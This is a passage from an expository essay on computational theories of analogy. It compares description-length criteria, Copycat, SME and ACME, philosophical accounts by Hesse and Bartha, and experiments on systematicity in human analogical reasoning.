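- L(f | M_B) covers the rule that turns abc into abd, "replace the last element by its successor".
- L(M_T | M_B) covers the change from the base's concepts to the target's. Here, letters become pairs of letters. If both domains use the same concepts, this term is zero.
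- L(t | M_T) covers the details that pick out iijjkk.

The answer adds nothing to the description length, because it follows from the rule and the change from letters to pairs. Applying that change to the rule gives "replace the last pair by its successor", which produces iijjll. Cornuejols's 1996 formula had only four terms: the base's model, the rule, the change of model and, in place of the two descriptions of the strings, the length of a description of how to change one string into the other.

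The 1998 paper gives the following costs in bits for three of the possible answers.

| | iijjll | iijjkl | iijjkd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the base | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Base, given its model | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Rule | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Change of model | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Target, given its model | 8 | 36 | 36 |
| **Total** | **35** | **67** | **68** |

Describing the letters as pairs instead of single letters takes five bits, but it shortens the description of the target from 36 bits to 8. The next-best answer of those considered is iijjd, at 62 bits.

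The 32-bit lead over iijjkl depends partly on how Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti decided, by hand, that someone who gives each answer would perceive the strings. For iijjkl they assumed a person who sees even abc as three separate letters, which accounts for 9 of the 32 bits. Under the code Cornuéjols used in 1996, the same two answers were only 3.3 bits apart.

The human evidence on this puzzle is also mixed. According to the 1998 paper, most people who rank the answers put iijjll first. But in survey counts that Cornuejols published in 1996, where people could give several answers, all 26 people gave iijjkl and only one gave iijjll. Both results could be right if people find it easier to recognise the neater answer than to think of it. Two other puzzles in the 1996 paper fit the criterion better. For xcg, 43 of 49 people gave xch, the answer with the shortest code. For srqp, 10 and 7 of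 34 people gave the two main answers, which tied at 16.7 bits. Cornuejols judged the comparison with human answers inconclusive.

### Why a short description might be a good guide

The formula is attractive because, unlike SME, it covers perception as well as matching. One also chooses the models M_B and M_T, and the target can change how one sees the base. Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti point out that if the target were "American Broadcasting Corporation", nobody would think of abc as the start of the alphabet.

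Cornuejols argued that description length explains several facts about analogy. People prefer abstract analogies to literal ones because an abstract concept that fits both domains has to be stated only once. They improve with practice because they learn which concepts are common, and common concepts get shorter codes. Carrying properties from base to target and back need not restore the original, because turning one model into another can require a longer description than the reverse. Explaining these already known facts supports the theory less than a successful prediction would.

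The more ambitious claim is that short analogies are more likely to be right. Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti treat analogy as the limiting case of induction, learning from a single example. Learning theory gives reasons to trust a hypothesis that comes from a restricted class and fits the data, but only if there are enough data and old and new cases follow the same rule. A single example is too little data, and the target of an analogy may need different concepts from its source. Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti concede that it is unclear why a simple interpretation of two situations should make the inference from one to the other more credible.

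The argument from Bayes' rule is similarly limited, because the shortest hypothesis is the most probable only if the code reflects how common things really are. Someone with false expectations about the world would have short descriptions for false analogies.

### ABC, ABD and IJK

In *A complexity based approach for solving Hofstadter’s analogies*, Murena, Dessalles and Cornuéjols (2017) tested the criterion with a fully specified language and a larger group of people. They write the puzzle "ABC is to ABD as IJK is to x" as ABC : ABD :: IJK : x, and they choose the x that gives the shortest program, in bits, for printing all four strings.

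A program in their language writes letters on a tape and then changes or adds to them. It can use a list of alphabets, a list of operations such as copying and reversing, and a short-term memory for pieces it needs again. It refers to an item by its position in a list. Referring to the first item takes 0 bits, each of the next two takes 1 bit, each of the next four takes 2 bits, and so on. The letters a, b and c take 3, 3 and 4 bits because each reference also names the kind of memory and the alphabet. Spelling out abc therefore takes 10 bits, whereas "alphabet, sequence, 3", which means the first three letters of the alphabet, takes 8. The separators between instructions add no bits.

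The program for the answer IJL has three lines.

- `let(alphabet, shift, ?, sequence, 3)` stores a run of three letters and leaves the starting point open.
- `let(mem,, ?, next_block, mem,, ?, last, increment)` stores the rule: write the run, move to the next string, write the run again and raise its last letter by one.
- `mem,,, next_block, mem,, 8` applies the rule twice. Without a shift it prints ABC and ABD, and with a shift of eight letters it prints IJK and IJL.

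Murena and colleagues calculate a description length of 37 bits for this solution. They give 38 bits for the rival answer IJD, which follows the rule "replace the last letter by D", but do not print its program. A simple version in their language stores a run of two letters, which yields AB and IJ, and then adds C, D, K and D separately. Those four letters alone take 4 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 17 bits. The program for IJD has to list letters that the more abstract solution generates from its rule.

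Murena and colleagues then gave a series of such puzzles, all starting from ABC : ABD, to 68 people aged 16 to 72. They compared the two most popular answers for each puzzle. Some of the results follow.

| Third string | Most popular answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| IJK | IJL: 93%, 37 bits | IJD: 2.9%, 38 bits |
| IJJKKK | IJJLLL: 40%, 52 bits | IJJKKL: 25%, 53 bits |
| BCA | BCB: 49%, 42 bits | BDA: 43%, 46 bits |
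| AABABC | AABABD: 74%, 33 bits | AACABD: 12%, 46 bits |
| 122333 | 122444: 40%, 56 bits | 122334: 31%, 49 bits |

The most popular answer had a shorter code than the runner-up in 12 of the 14 different puzzles. The exceptions were 122333 and XYZ. For XYZ, 85 per cent of people wrapped round from Z to A and answered XYA, although its code was 40 bits long and the runner-up's was only 34.

The criterion put the two answers in the right order in twelve of fourteen cases, which is a good result given how simple its description language is. But it did not predict the sizes of the differences. If code lengths corresponded to probabilities, a one-bit lead would mean odds of 2 to 1, and a 13-bit lead would mean odds of about 8,000 to 1. In the study, the odds were 32 to 1 for IJK, where the lead was one bit, and 6 to 1 for AABABC, where it was 13 bits. The lead was a single bit in five of the twelve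 successes.

Murena and colleagues blame their language for both failures, since it has no compact way to express the pattern in 122333 and needs extra bits to describe a circular alphabet. This is plausible, but the language's limits may also have helped the criterion match people's answers. For 135, 63 per cent of people answered 136, which took 35 bits to describe, against 37 for 137. The language cannot express counting in twos, and one that could might well give 137 the shorter description. A fair test would choose the language before anyone sees the answers.

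The study also suggests that people may miss an answer they would prefer. Almost nobody noticed that AABABC can be read as A-AB-ABC, which points to the answer AABABCD, but people judged that reading more relevant once they saw it. A criterion can therefore identify the best answer without predicting which answer people think of first.

Rijsdijk and Sileno, in *Solving Hofstadter’s Analogies using Structural Information Theory*, approach such puzzles with a code from structural information theory, a theory of perception that uses measures of complexity to predict how people organise what they see. Their program, PISA, looks for descriptions built from iteration, symmetry and alternation, and combines this with some processing based on distances.

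Fan and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Logic Analogy Learning*, compared PISA with Metacat, a successor of Copycat, and with their own neural network, Noan. On 11 of the puzzles from the 2017 study, each program's top answer matched the most popular human answer 8 times. On 20 harder puzzles that Rijsdijk and Sileno had given to 35 people, Noan matched the most popular answer on 18, PISA on 11 and Metacat on 6. PISA did badly on swaps, such as ABC : BAC :: IJKL : x, where most people answer JIKL. Its score of 11 out of 20 shows how much success depends on which regularities a code can express. Noan's lead is less impressive than it looks, because Noan only had to rank 20 candidate answers that Fan and Zhang had drawn up by hand.

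### Complexity that nobody can compute

No program can compute K(x) for every x, so the standard approach is to fix a simpler language and use the shortest description found in that language. Murena (2022) explains in *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity* that the length of this description is an upper bound on K(x), up to a constant, and that the choice of language introduces a bias of the kind any form of induction needs.

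The reply makes the criterion usable, but it gives up some of Kolmogorov complexity's independence from the choice of language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a string's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it could easily exceed the whole description of a 37-bit puzzle, so the theorem does not guarantee that IJL would also give the shortest description in another language.

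Comparing upper bounds is also risky. If one answer can be described in at most 37 bits and another in at most 38, the second may still turn out to be shorter if someone finds a better program for it. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026), which also bases its measure of structure on Kolmogorov complexity, explicitly assumes that the differences of interest are too large for coding overheads to reverse, and a one-bit gap is too small to meet that condition.

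A restricted language can at least make the shortest description computable. In the language that Murena and others designed for word analogies in 2020, one can always determine whether a program will stop. If every instruction also takes at least one bit, a finite search will find the shortest description, because only finitely many programs are shorter than one already found, and one can check them all. The search may take far too long, but SME has the same kind of practical difficulty.

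### Word forms as a test of prediction

Letter puzzles have no correct answer, so they can only show what people prefer, but analogies from grammar do have one. For example, if German *setzen* becomes *setzte*, then *lachen* becomes *lachte*. Murena and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Analogies on Words based on Minimal Complexity Transformation*, look for the shortest transformation that produces the first pair of words and also applies to the third word.

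Their language has no alphabetical order and no grammar. It can only write letters, group them, store a pattern with gaps and fill the gaps. For the French puzzle *apte : inapte :: élu : x*, the program stores the pattern "a word, then *in* followed by the same word" and fills the gap with *apte* and then with *élu*, which yields *inélu*. A pattern with two gaps can insert a letter in the middle of a word, and one that repeats a single gap can double a word, as in the Indonesian plural *pria-pria*.

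Earlier methods mostly relied on axioms, such as the rule that if A is to B as C is to D, then A is to C as B is to D. One of them, Alea, cuts up the three known words at random, recombines the pieces many times and ranks the results by how often they appear. *A Neural Approach for Detecting Morphological Analogies* (Alsaidi, Decker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shortest-transformation method outperformed Alea and another axiom-based method on Sigmorphon2016, a collection of inflected words in ten languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Navajo and Turkish.

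This is better evidence of a link between brevity and truth than the letter puzzles, because the right answer is not a matter of taste. But the 2020 paper itself cites the view that languages tend to become more regular as people pass them on, except in their most frequent words. That would explain why short rules work well here, and they may not work as well in domains where nothing has favoured them.

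*Tackling Morphological Analogies Using Deep Learning* (Alsaidi, Marquer and colleagues, 2021) reports that neural networks trained on up to 50,000 analogies per language outperform the symbolic methods, both at recognising correct analogies and at solving incomplete ones. Murena is a co-author, so the report does not come from a rival group. But the networks had advantages. Their test data included irregular forms such as *be : was :: go : went*, which a method that sees only one example has little chance of solving. The networks also solve an analogy by picking the nearest word from a known vocabulary, while the complexity method constructs the answer letter by letter and can produce words it has never seen. Some of the networks' lead may therefore come from knowing the language rather than from a better way of choosing a match.

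### When the base is no help

Most programs answer any puzzle, including senseless ones. Murena gives the example ABC : HIC :: BFQ : x, for which people struggle to find a satisfying answer. He proposes judging whether an analogy is worth making by the number of bits that the base saves.

Let t now stand for the target problem together with its answer. Without the base, the cheapest two-part description of the target has the length

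min over M of [K(M) + K(t | M)].

If the base's model M_B is already available, the length becomes

min over M of [K(M | M_B) + K(t | M)].

If this difference, the saving, is at least η bits, Murena calls the base's model, M_B, weakly η-reusable. Strong reusability requires M_B to save at least η bits in describing every model that would have been best for the target on its own. Murena then extends these measures from models to cases by taking M_B from the base case itself.

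An example from Murena, with numbers added here for illustration, shows why the distinction matters. Suppose two models, M₁ and M₂, describe the target equally well, each leaving 5 bits of detail to specify. M₁ takes 12 bits to describe and M₂ takes 10, so without the base M₂ gives the shorter total, 15 bits. Now suppose that the base's model yields M₁ with no extra bits but does not shorten the description of M₂. M₁ then gives the shorter total, 5 bits. The base's model is weakly reusable because it saves 10 bits, but it does so by replacing M₂, the best model for the target alone, with M₁. It is not strongly reusable, because M₂ still takes 10 bits to describe. A large saving therefore does not show that the base has led to the model one would have chosen for the target alone.

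Comparing two domains can also reveal structure that neither shows by itself. Elmoznino and colleagues measure this, using computer programs as their main illustration. Suppose the same block of code occurs once in each of two programs, and that writing it out takes 20 bits, defining it as a reusable function takes 23, and each use of the function takes 5. Writing the block out is shorter for one program (20 bits against 28), but the function is shorter for the two together (33 bits against 40). The shortest description of the pair therefore contains a function that is absent from the shortest description of each program alone.

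Elmoznino and colleagues' measure is the number of bits needed to describe the best model of the whole, given the best models of the parts. It resembles Gentner and Forbus's claim that aligning two domains can reveal a common system nobody had noticed in either. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues use approximations, with which they generate strings and images that contain nested patterns. The measure does not rank analogies as Cornuéjols's formula does. It is close to zero for two unrelated programs, and also when the second program needs only functions that the first already had. In an analogy, the change of model would then take no extra bits.

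## Choosing by purpose, by cause or by redescribing the domains

Anyone can calculate a structural evaluation score or a description length without knowing what an analogy is for, or whether a connection in the base is a cause or a coincidence. Several critics think these measures therefore leave out what decides between matches. Holyoak and Thagard also consider the reasoner's purpose. Hesse and a later philosopher, Paul Bartha, ask what kind of connection holds in the base. Hofstadter and his colleagues argue that most of the work goes into producing the two descriptions, before anyone matches them.

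### Purpose as one pressure among several

In *Analog mind*, Holyoak and Thagard describe their multiconstraint theory, in which similarity, structure and purpose together guide people towards a coherent analogy. None of these constraints is absolute. SME rejects any mapping that gives an item two counterparts, while the multiconstraint theory counts this against the mapping but lets strong support from elsewhere outweigh it.

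Their program ACME (Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine, 1989) turns the theory into a network. It creates one unit for each possible correspondence, and the unit's activation is a number that indicates how well supported the correspondence is. Excitatory links join units that support each other, so the unit for a match between two statements raises the activation of the units for their predicates and arguments, and vice versa. Inhibitory links join rivals, such as two units that give the same item different counterparts. Two other units stay active throughout. One supports matches between predicates with similar meanings, and the other supports correspondences that matter for the reasoner's purpose. ACME updates the activations repeatedly until they settle, then matches each item to the counterpart whose unit is most active.

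Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, used ACME to predict how people would match the Gulf crisis of 1991 with the Second World War. If Saddam Hussein corresponds to Hitler, President Bush could correspond to Roosevelt or Churchill. Which leader he matches affects which country the United States matches, because LEADS(Bush, United States) can match either LEADS(Roosevelt, United States) or LEADS(Churchill, Britain).

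A toy network with numbers chosen here shows how settling works. It has four units:

- Bush → Roosevelt and United States → United States, which support each other;
- Bush → Churchill and United States → Britain, which also support each other.

Each unit starts at 0.5. In every round it gains 0.2 times the activation of its ally and loses 0.2 times the activation of its rival, and its activation stays between 0 and 1. Because the two pairs are symmetric, all four units stay at 0.5. Suppose the unit that matches the United States with itself gains an extra 0.05 per round for similarity. After three rounds that unit is at 0.65, Bush → Roosevelt at 0.53, Bush → Churchill at 0.50 and United States → Britain at 0.47. After ten rounds both units in the Roosevelt pair are at 1 and both in the Churchill pair are at 0, although only the match between the countries in the Roosevelt pair received extra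 support.

Purpose can reverse the result. Suppose a speechwriter wants to present Bush as a new Churchill, so Bush → Churchill gains 0.1 per round while the similarity bonus stays the same. After 14 rounds, Bush → Churchill and United States → Britain are both at 1 and the other two are at 0. The purpose directly favored only the match between leaders, but the structural links also raised the match between countries.

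Spellman and Holyoak report that the analogy led people to assign the participants a coherent system of roles. This result fits ACME but does not show that the constraints must be soft, because SME's strict rules would also keep leaders together with their countries.

To represent purpose in ACME, the user can mark a particular correspondence as presumed, as in the speechwriter's case, or mark an item as important. Importance adds support to every correspondence that involves the item, so it makes the item more likely to be matched but does not favour one candidate over another. According to Burns and Holyoak, structural constraints dominate ACME's mappings. Purpose therefore supplements structure in ACME, and the two theories are more alike than their slogans suggest.

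Soft constraints can also blend two incompatible mappings. If the bonuses for similarity and purpose in the toy network are equal, Bush → Churchill and United States → United States both climb to 1, and the other two units stay at 0.5. Taking the most active unit for each item then gives a mapping in which the LEADS statement has no match. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) raise this kind of mixture as an objection to ACME in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They discuss two pictures. In one, a robot does the repairing, and in the other, a man repairs a similar robot. People match robot with robot or repairer with repairer, but they do not mix the two. SME produces both interpretations and usually ranks the match of roles higher, whereas they say ACME settles on a single blend. The researchers developed SME, so they are not neutral judges, but the toy network shows how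 a blend can arise.

Supporters of structure-mapping theory agree that purposes matter, but they think purposes act before and after the mapping, and that the matching itself can proceed without a goal. Beforehand, the reasoner's situation affects what goes into the descriptions, which Forbus and colleagues treat as the knowledge someone brings to a topic in a particular context. Afterwards, the reasoner chooses among the mappings and decides which candidate inferences are worth testing. For example, someone who wants to cool the coffee could leave the diameters out of the water description, or could let SME find its three mappings and pick the one about pressure.

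This arrangement often gives the same result as ACME. The results differ when the purpose favours a mapping that SME never returns, because a filter applied after the mapping cannot select it. This could happen with the greedy version of SME, which builds only a few mappings. Purpose and mapping have also become less strictly separated. Forbus and colleagues allow the system's current goals to trigger a rewording of statements that fail to match, and by 2017 larger programs could impose filters on SME's mapping. The remaining question is mostly when purposes affect human thinking, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

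Purpose is harder to use for an agent that has replaced its world model. The person with the coffee knows what cold coffee is before making any comparison, but De Blanc's agent has no goal stated in the terms of its new model. The mapping is supposed to provide that goal, so the goal can't also help to choose the mapping unless some part of the goal already has a meaning in the new model.

### Causes, proofs and correlations

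In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Hesse laid out an analogy as a table with two columns. For sound and light, the rows pair echoes with reflections, loudness with brightness and pitch with colour. The horizontal relations are similarities between the paired items. The vertical relations connect the items within one domain, and Hesse required them to be causal. She set two further conditions. People must be able to recognise the horizontal similarities before they have a theory that explains them, and the target must not be known to lack any property essential to the causal connection in the base. The first condition conflicts directly with Gentner, who discards resemblances between objects.

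Hesse's requirement of a causal connection gives a clear reason to ignore many matches. The beaker's diameter has no causal connection with the flow in the example, so it gives no reason to expect anything about the coffee. But the requirement also excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including crooked motion and conduction by metals. Since pointed metal attracts the fluid, he expected it to attract lightning too. Franklin knew that the twelve properties and the attraction to points occurred together in the fluid, but the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* points out that nobody knew of a causal connection between them.

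Bartha's articulation model, set out in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), accommodates such cases. It requires the person making the argument to state a prior association, an explicit connection in the base between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. It also requires potential for generalisation, meaning some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. The prior association can be a proof, a causal account or a correlation. It can run from the known similarities to the new feature, as in a prediction, or from the new feature to the similarities, as when the feature would explain them.

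A mathematical example shows how the association guides the judgement. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? A standard proof of the fact about rectangles uses the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means. For sides a and b,

ab ≤ ((a + b)/2)²,

with equality only when a = b. The perimeter fixes the right-hand side, so the square is best. Someone judging the analogy can now ask whether this step depends on having only two sides. It does not, because the inequality holds for any number of positive quantities. For a box with edges a, b and c and surface area S = 2(ab + bc + ca), one can apply it to the three products ab, bc and ca:

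(abc)² = ab · bc · ca ≤ ((ab + bc + ca)/3)³ = (S/6)³.

Equality requires ab = bc = ca, which makes the box a cube, so in this case the conjecture becomes a theorem. Usually the reasoner can check only that there is no known obstacle, but the proof in the base still indicates which differences to worry about. Boxes obviously differ from rectangles in having an extra dimension, and the proof gives a reason to think this difference is harmless.

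On this view, depth of nesting is a poor substitute for knowing what the higher-order relation is. CAUSE[PUSH(a, b), COLLIDE(b, c)] has order 2. One can embed it in a deeper statement:

DOUBTS(Bill, SAYS(Ann, CAUSE[PUSH(a, b), COLLIDE(b, c)])).

The new statement has order 4, and a similar statement in the target would raise the match's structural score. But Bill's doubts give no reason to expect a collision in the target. Depth also does not distinguish PRECEDES from CAUSE when they have the same arguments, although a cause supports a prediction more strongly than a mere sequence of events does.

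Supporters of systematicity can answer that they never meant to count every nested statement. Gentner and Forbus refer to "higher order constraining relations, such as causal, mathematical, or spatial relations". The word "constraining" brings their view closer to Bartha's, and it would exclude Bill's doubts. But SME doesn't check whether a relation constrains anything, so whoever prepares the descriptions has to. Bartha's model, by contrast, helps someone judge an argument whose correspondences have already been identified, but it gives no procedure for finding them and no score for ranking two arguments that both pass.

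Lee and Holyoak (2008), in *The Role of Causal Models in Analogical Inference*, tested one consequence of the causal view. They used bases in which some causes tended to produce an effect and another tended to prevent it, but the effect still occurred. When the target lacked the preventive cause, people judged it less similar to the base but thought the effect was more likely. A third experiment extended the result to analogies between different domains.

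A calculation with illustrative numbers makes the finding look sensible. Suppose each of two producing causes brings about the effect with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and the preventive cause blocks it with probability 0.6. A target with all three causes shows the effect with probability (1 − 0.5²) × 0.4 = 0.30. A target without the preventive cause shows it with probability 0.75. The first target matches three causes in the base and the second only two, so ranking the inferences by how much the structures overlap puts them in the wrong order.

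The experiments are strong evidence against using structural overlap to measure confidence in an inference. They are weaker evidence against using systematicity to choose the mapping, because the producing causes have the same counterparts in both targets. The difference between the targets affects how far a reasoner should believe the candidate inference, and Falkenhainer and colleagues had already denied that SME's score measures this. But the result does count against their claim that a good structural match has the form of a well-supported argument, because a matched PREVENT statement improves the match while weakening the argument.

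### Describing and matching at the same time

The accounts so far largely take the descriptions of the two domains for granted. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argue that this hides the hardest part, which is forming those descriptions. They hold that "high-level perception", their term for the process of understanding a situation in terms of concepts, is inseparable from the rest of thinking, even in principle. They conclude that one can't defend a program such as SME by imagining a separate module that will supply finished descriptions.

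The atom example shows why this objection is serious. Somebody has to decide that mass, attraction and revolution belong in the description, and that sunspots and the colours of hot gases do not. They also have to use the same predicate, such as ATTRACTS, for the pull of the sun and the pull of the nucleus. Once both descriptions contain ATTRACTS and REVOLVES-AROUND, much of Rutherford's insight is already in the input. Keane (2012), in *Deconstructing Analogy*, connects this objection with how SME reduces the work of matching. Because SME restricts matches by type and predicate, its success depends heavily on the structure somebody has written into the descriptions.

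Fixed types can also rule out matches that people see at once. *Learning to See Analogies* (Blank, 1997) gives the example of five objects arranged in a circle, which might be described as a relation among the five, CIRCLE-OF(…). A program that keeps relations and objects strictly apart can't match this relation with a single round object, although the arrangement and the object have the same shape.

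Copycat, the program by Hofstadter and Mitchell, builds its descriptions while it matches them. In one puzzle, abc becomes abd and the program has to work out what xyz should become. Copycat's alphabet doesn't wrap round from z to a, so z has no successor.

- **Codelets** are small pieces of code that each do one job. One might notice that b follows a, another might group some letters or propose that c corresponds to z, and another might suggest a rule. Copycat picks the next codelet partly at random, so describing, matching and guessing the rule all overlap.
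- **The slipnet** is a network of concepts such as "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost" and "rightmost". Weighted links indicate which concepts can replace each other, or "slip". Each concept also has a conceptual depth, and deeper concepts slip less easily.
- **Temperature** is a number that is high when the structures built so far fit together badly. At high temperature Copycat chooses more randomly, and at low temperature it mostly follows the most promising option.

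Suppose a program chooses between two options with strengths 4 and 1, and the odds are the ratio of these strengths after each is raised to a power k, which is lower at higher temperatures. At a high temperature, with k = 0.5, the odds are 2 to 1, so the program picks the weaker option a third of the time. At a low temperature, with k = 3, the odds are 64 to 1.

Copycat finds the most interesting answer to the xyz puzzle roughly as follows. Codelets describe abc and xyz as runs of successors, match a with x and c with z, and propose the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". The temperature falls. The rule then fails because nothing follows z, so the temperature rises and codelets break up some of what they have built. Copycat may now use the fact that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z the last. If "first" slips to "last", a can correspond to z. Since a is at the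 left end of its string and z is at the right end of its string, "leftmost" slips to "rightmost" and the program reads xyz backwards, as a run of predecessors. "Successor" then slips to "predecessor". The translated rule is "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz.

Copycat gives the cruder answer xyd far more often, but it tends to finish at a lower temperature when it finds wyz, which means it rates wyz more highly. Matching the strings from left to right was a good structural match that failed only when the program tried to use it, and this failure led to a new description. The formula of Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti would count the same change of concepts toward the description length, but it doesn't provide a way to discover that such a change would help.

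### The reply from structure-mapping theory

Forbus and colleagues accept that comparing two things can change how people describe them. They cite an experiment in which people compared drawings of creatures with bumpy hands. People said that an ambiguous creature had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. But Forbus and colleagues deny that such effects make perception and matching inseparable. They point out that breathing and blood circulation also depend on each other, yet biologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately.

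They propose that the two processes alternate. At first, a person might notice only "bumps". Matching this rough description with another creature yields the candidate inference that there are three prongs, which guides a closer second look. The drawings limit what a comparison can do, since people would not see six prongs whichever creature they used for the match. PHINEAS had already alternated in a similar way when it learned about heat from liquid flow. Mitchell herself had analysed Copycat into parts that build descriptions and parts that compare them. These examples are a good answer to the claim that the two processes cannot be separated in principle, because one working program that separates them is enough to refute it.

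The reply also turns the charge of hand-tailoring against Copycat. Its designers set the links in the slipnet, their weights and the conceptual depths by hand. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, notes that the codelets could be criticized similarly, since a program's designer also has to write them in advance. Forbus and colleagues conclude that Copycat can't make a match its designers did not foresee. They illustrate this with another puzzle. If abc becomes abd, should Mercury, Venus, Earth become Mercury, Venus, Mars or Mercury, Venus, Jupiter? SME can choose Mars if one description orders letters by place in the alphabet and the other orders planets by distance from the sun. Copycat would need a link between the two orderings before it started.

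But this example also supports Hofstadter's side. SME can align the orderings only if both descriptions express them with the same relation. Forbus and colleagues make the condition explicit in another case. SME would fail to match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), but it can match them after somebody rewrites both as comparisons of a quantity:

GREATER[LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina)]

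GREATER[SIZE(Bruno), SIZE(Peewee)]

Rewriting the two facts shows what they have in common, and SME then uses it. Forbus and colleagues prefer this to relaxing the rule that matched predicates must be identical, and they suggest that children learn to redescribe their experience this way as they acquire language. The two camps therefore agree that redescription can be essential, but disagree about whether one general matching process can work for all the resulting descriptions.

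Copycat provides little evidence on that question because it works only on strings of letters. It cannot retrieve a base from memory or keep what it has learned from a comparison. It also perceives little, since it starts with the identity and order of the letters and could not notice that b and p are flipped versions of each other. Forbus and colleagues also compared the size of the problems. An early Copycat demonstration involved 9 entities and 15 relations, whereas a heat problem for PHINEAS had 11 entities and 88 relations. This comparison answers the charge that structure-mapping programs work only on tiny descriptions, but not the charge that somebody chose the right facts, because a long description can be as carefully selected as a short one.

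Later work answers the objection better. In 1992, Chalmers and colleagues predicted that hand-coded descriptions would be a dead end. Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades SME has mostly received its descriptions from other programs, such as systems for language and vision. One of these, CogSketch, turns drawings into statements about edges, shapes and positions. With SME doing the comparisons, it scored in the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Nobody has to describe each puzzle by hand, but the designers still chose the general vocabulary, including relations such as "above" and "touching". Part of the original objection therefore remains, because a match between two domains depends on having words that apply to both.

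## Whether people choose matches by systematicity

To test whether people prefer connected relations, an experimenter needs two matches that are equally good on their own and differ only in what they connect to. Clement and Gentner (1991), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, built such pairs into stories about invented creatures and machines, so that participants couldn't answer from what they already knew. They ran three experiments with a total of 128 students at the University of Illinois.

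### Tams and robots

One of the stories is about the Tams, creatures on a distant planet that live on rock and grind minerals out of it with their underbellies. It contains two chains of cause and effect:

- A Tam uses up the minerals in one spot and has to move along the rock, so it sometimes stops using its underbelly.
- A Tam's underbelly adapts to the rock it lives on, so it cannot function on a new rock.

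The target story is about robots that gather data from planets with probes. The robots sometimes stop using their probes, and the probes cannot function on a new planet. Both facts match facts about the Tams, but in each version of the story only one of them has a matching cause. In one version, the robots stop because they have exhausted the data in one place, as the Tams exhaust their minerals, but the probes fail because the robots cannot pack them well enough to survive the flight. In the other version, the probes fail because they have adapted to one planet, as underbellies adapt to one rock, but the robots stop because their computers overheat.

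In symbols, the base contains CAUSE(X, B₁) and CAUSE(Y, B₂), and the target contains CAUSE(X′, T₁) and CAUSE(Z, T₂). T₁ matches B₁ as well as T₂ matches B₂, and X′ matches X, but Z does not match Y. Each of the four facts has a cause, so the two facts in each story are equally deeply nested. The two matches differ only in whether the stories also share the causal system around the matched facts.

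In Experiment 1, 24 students read four such pairs of stories and rated how well each fact supported the claim that the two stories were analogous. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the fact with the shared cause 6.28 on average and the other fact 4.89. Another 24 students read only the target stories and rated how important each fact was. Their averages were 5.22 and 5.31, so the facts with shared causes did not simply seem more important. When the students who had read both stories had to pick one fact, they picked the one with the shared cause 76 times out of 96. They explained 56 of those choices by the similar cause and only 12 by the similarity of the fact itself. Some of the exceptions also fit the pattern, because students who picked the other fact often thought the target story had a matching cause when it did not.

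Because rating a finished match is easier than drawing a conclusion from one, Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the target story in Experiments 2 and 3 but left the causes of those facts in place. They then asked people to predict one new thing about the robots. In Experiment 3, people also had to memorise the base story and could not look back at it. After making their own prediction, people chose between the two missing facts.

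| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read both stories | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Predicted the fact with the shared cause | – | 53% | 53% |
| Predicted the other fact | – | 12% | 22% |
| Predicted something else | – | 27% | 18% |
| Chose the fact with the shared cause over the other | 79% | 73% | 63% |
| Same choice by people who read only the target | 50% | 45% | 33% |

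The remaining predictions included both facts. People who had read only the target included neither fact in about three quarters of their predictions in Experiment 2 and four fifths in Experiment 3, so neither fact was an obvious guess.

Clement and Gentner describe the effect as somewhat weaker in Experiment 3 and attribute this to poor memory. For one of the three base stories, 42 per cent of people made a mistake on a comprehension test, and for that story people predicted the two facts equally often. But people who saw only the target in Experiment 3 tended to predict the fact without the shared cause, so the materials were biased against the expected result. The last two rows of the table differ by 28 to 30 points in every experiment, so by this measure the preference was as strong when people relied on memory as when they had the text in front of them.

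The experiments do not show why people preferred the fact with the shared cause. Its cause is an additional match, so people might favour any fact with other matches nearby, whether or not they are connected to it. Clement and Gentner reply that adding an unrelated match, such as a remark in both stories that eggplants come in many varieties, would hardly make the next fact more attractive. This is plausible and agrees with the reasons people gave, but the experiments did not test it.

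The object correspondences also stayed the same whichever fact people picked. To avoid confusion, Clement and Gentner wrote the stories so that tams always matched robots and underbellies always matched probes. The choice is therefore like the one between pressure and diameter in the water example, where the beaker corresponds to the coffee on both readings, and unlike the choice between matching the water with the heat and matching it with the coffee. The experiments are good evidence about which facts people count as part of an analogy, but they do not show how people choose between conflicting sets of correspondences.

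### When look-alikes play different roles

A study of children did create such a conflict. In *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, Gentner and Toupin (1985) expected connected knowledge to help people notice mistakes in a mapping. Suppose a student learning about the atom swaps two objects and concludes that the electron is more massive than the nucleus. If the student knows only separate facts about the solar system, nothing looks wrong. But a student who knows that the difference in mass causes the planet to revolve around the sun can see that the lighter body revolves in the solar system, whereas the heavier one revolves in the student's atom, and so has reason to recheck the correspondences.

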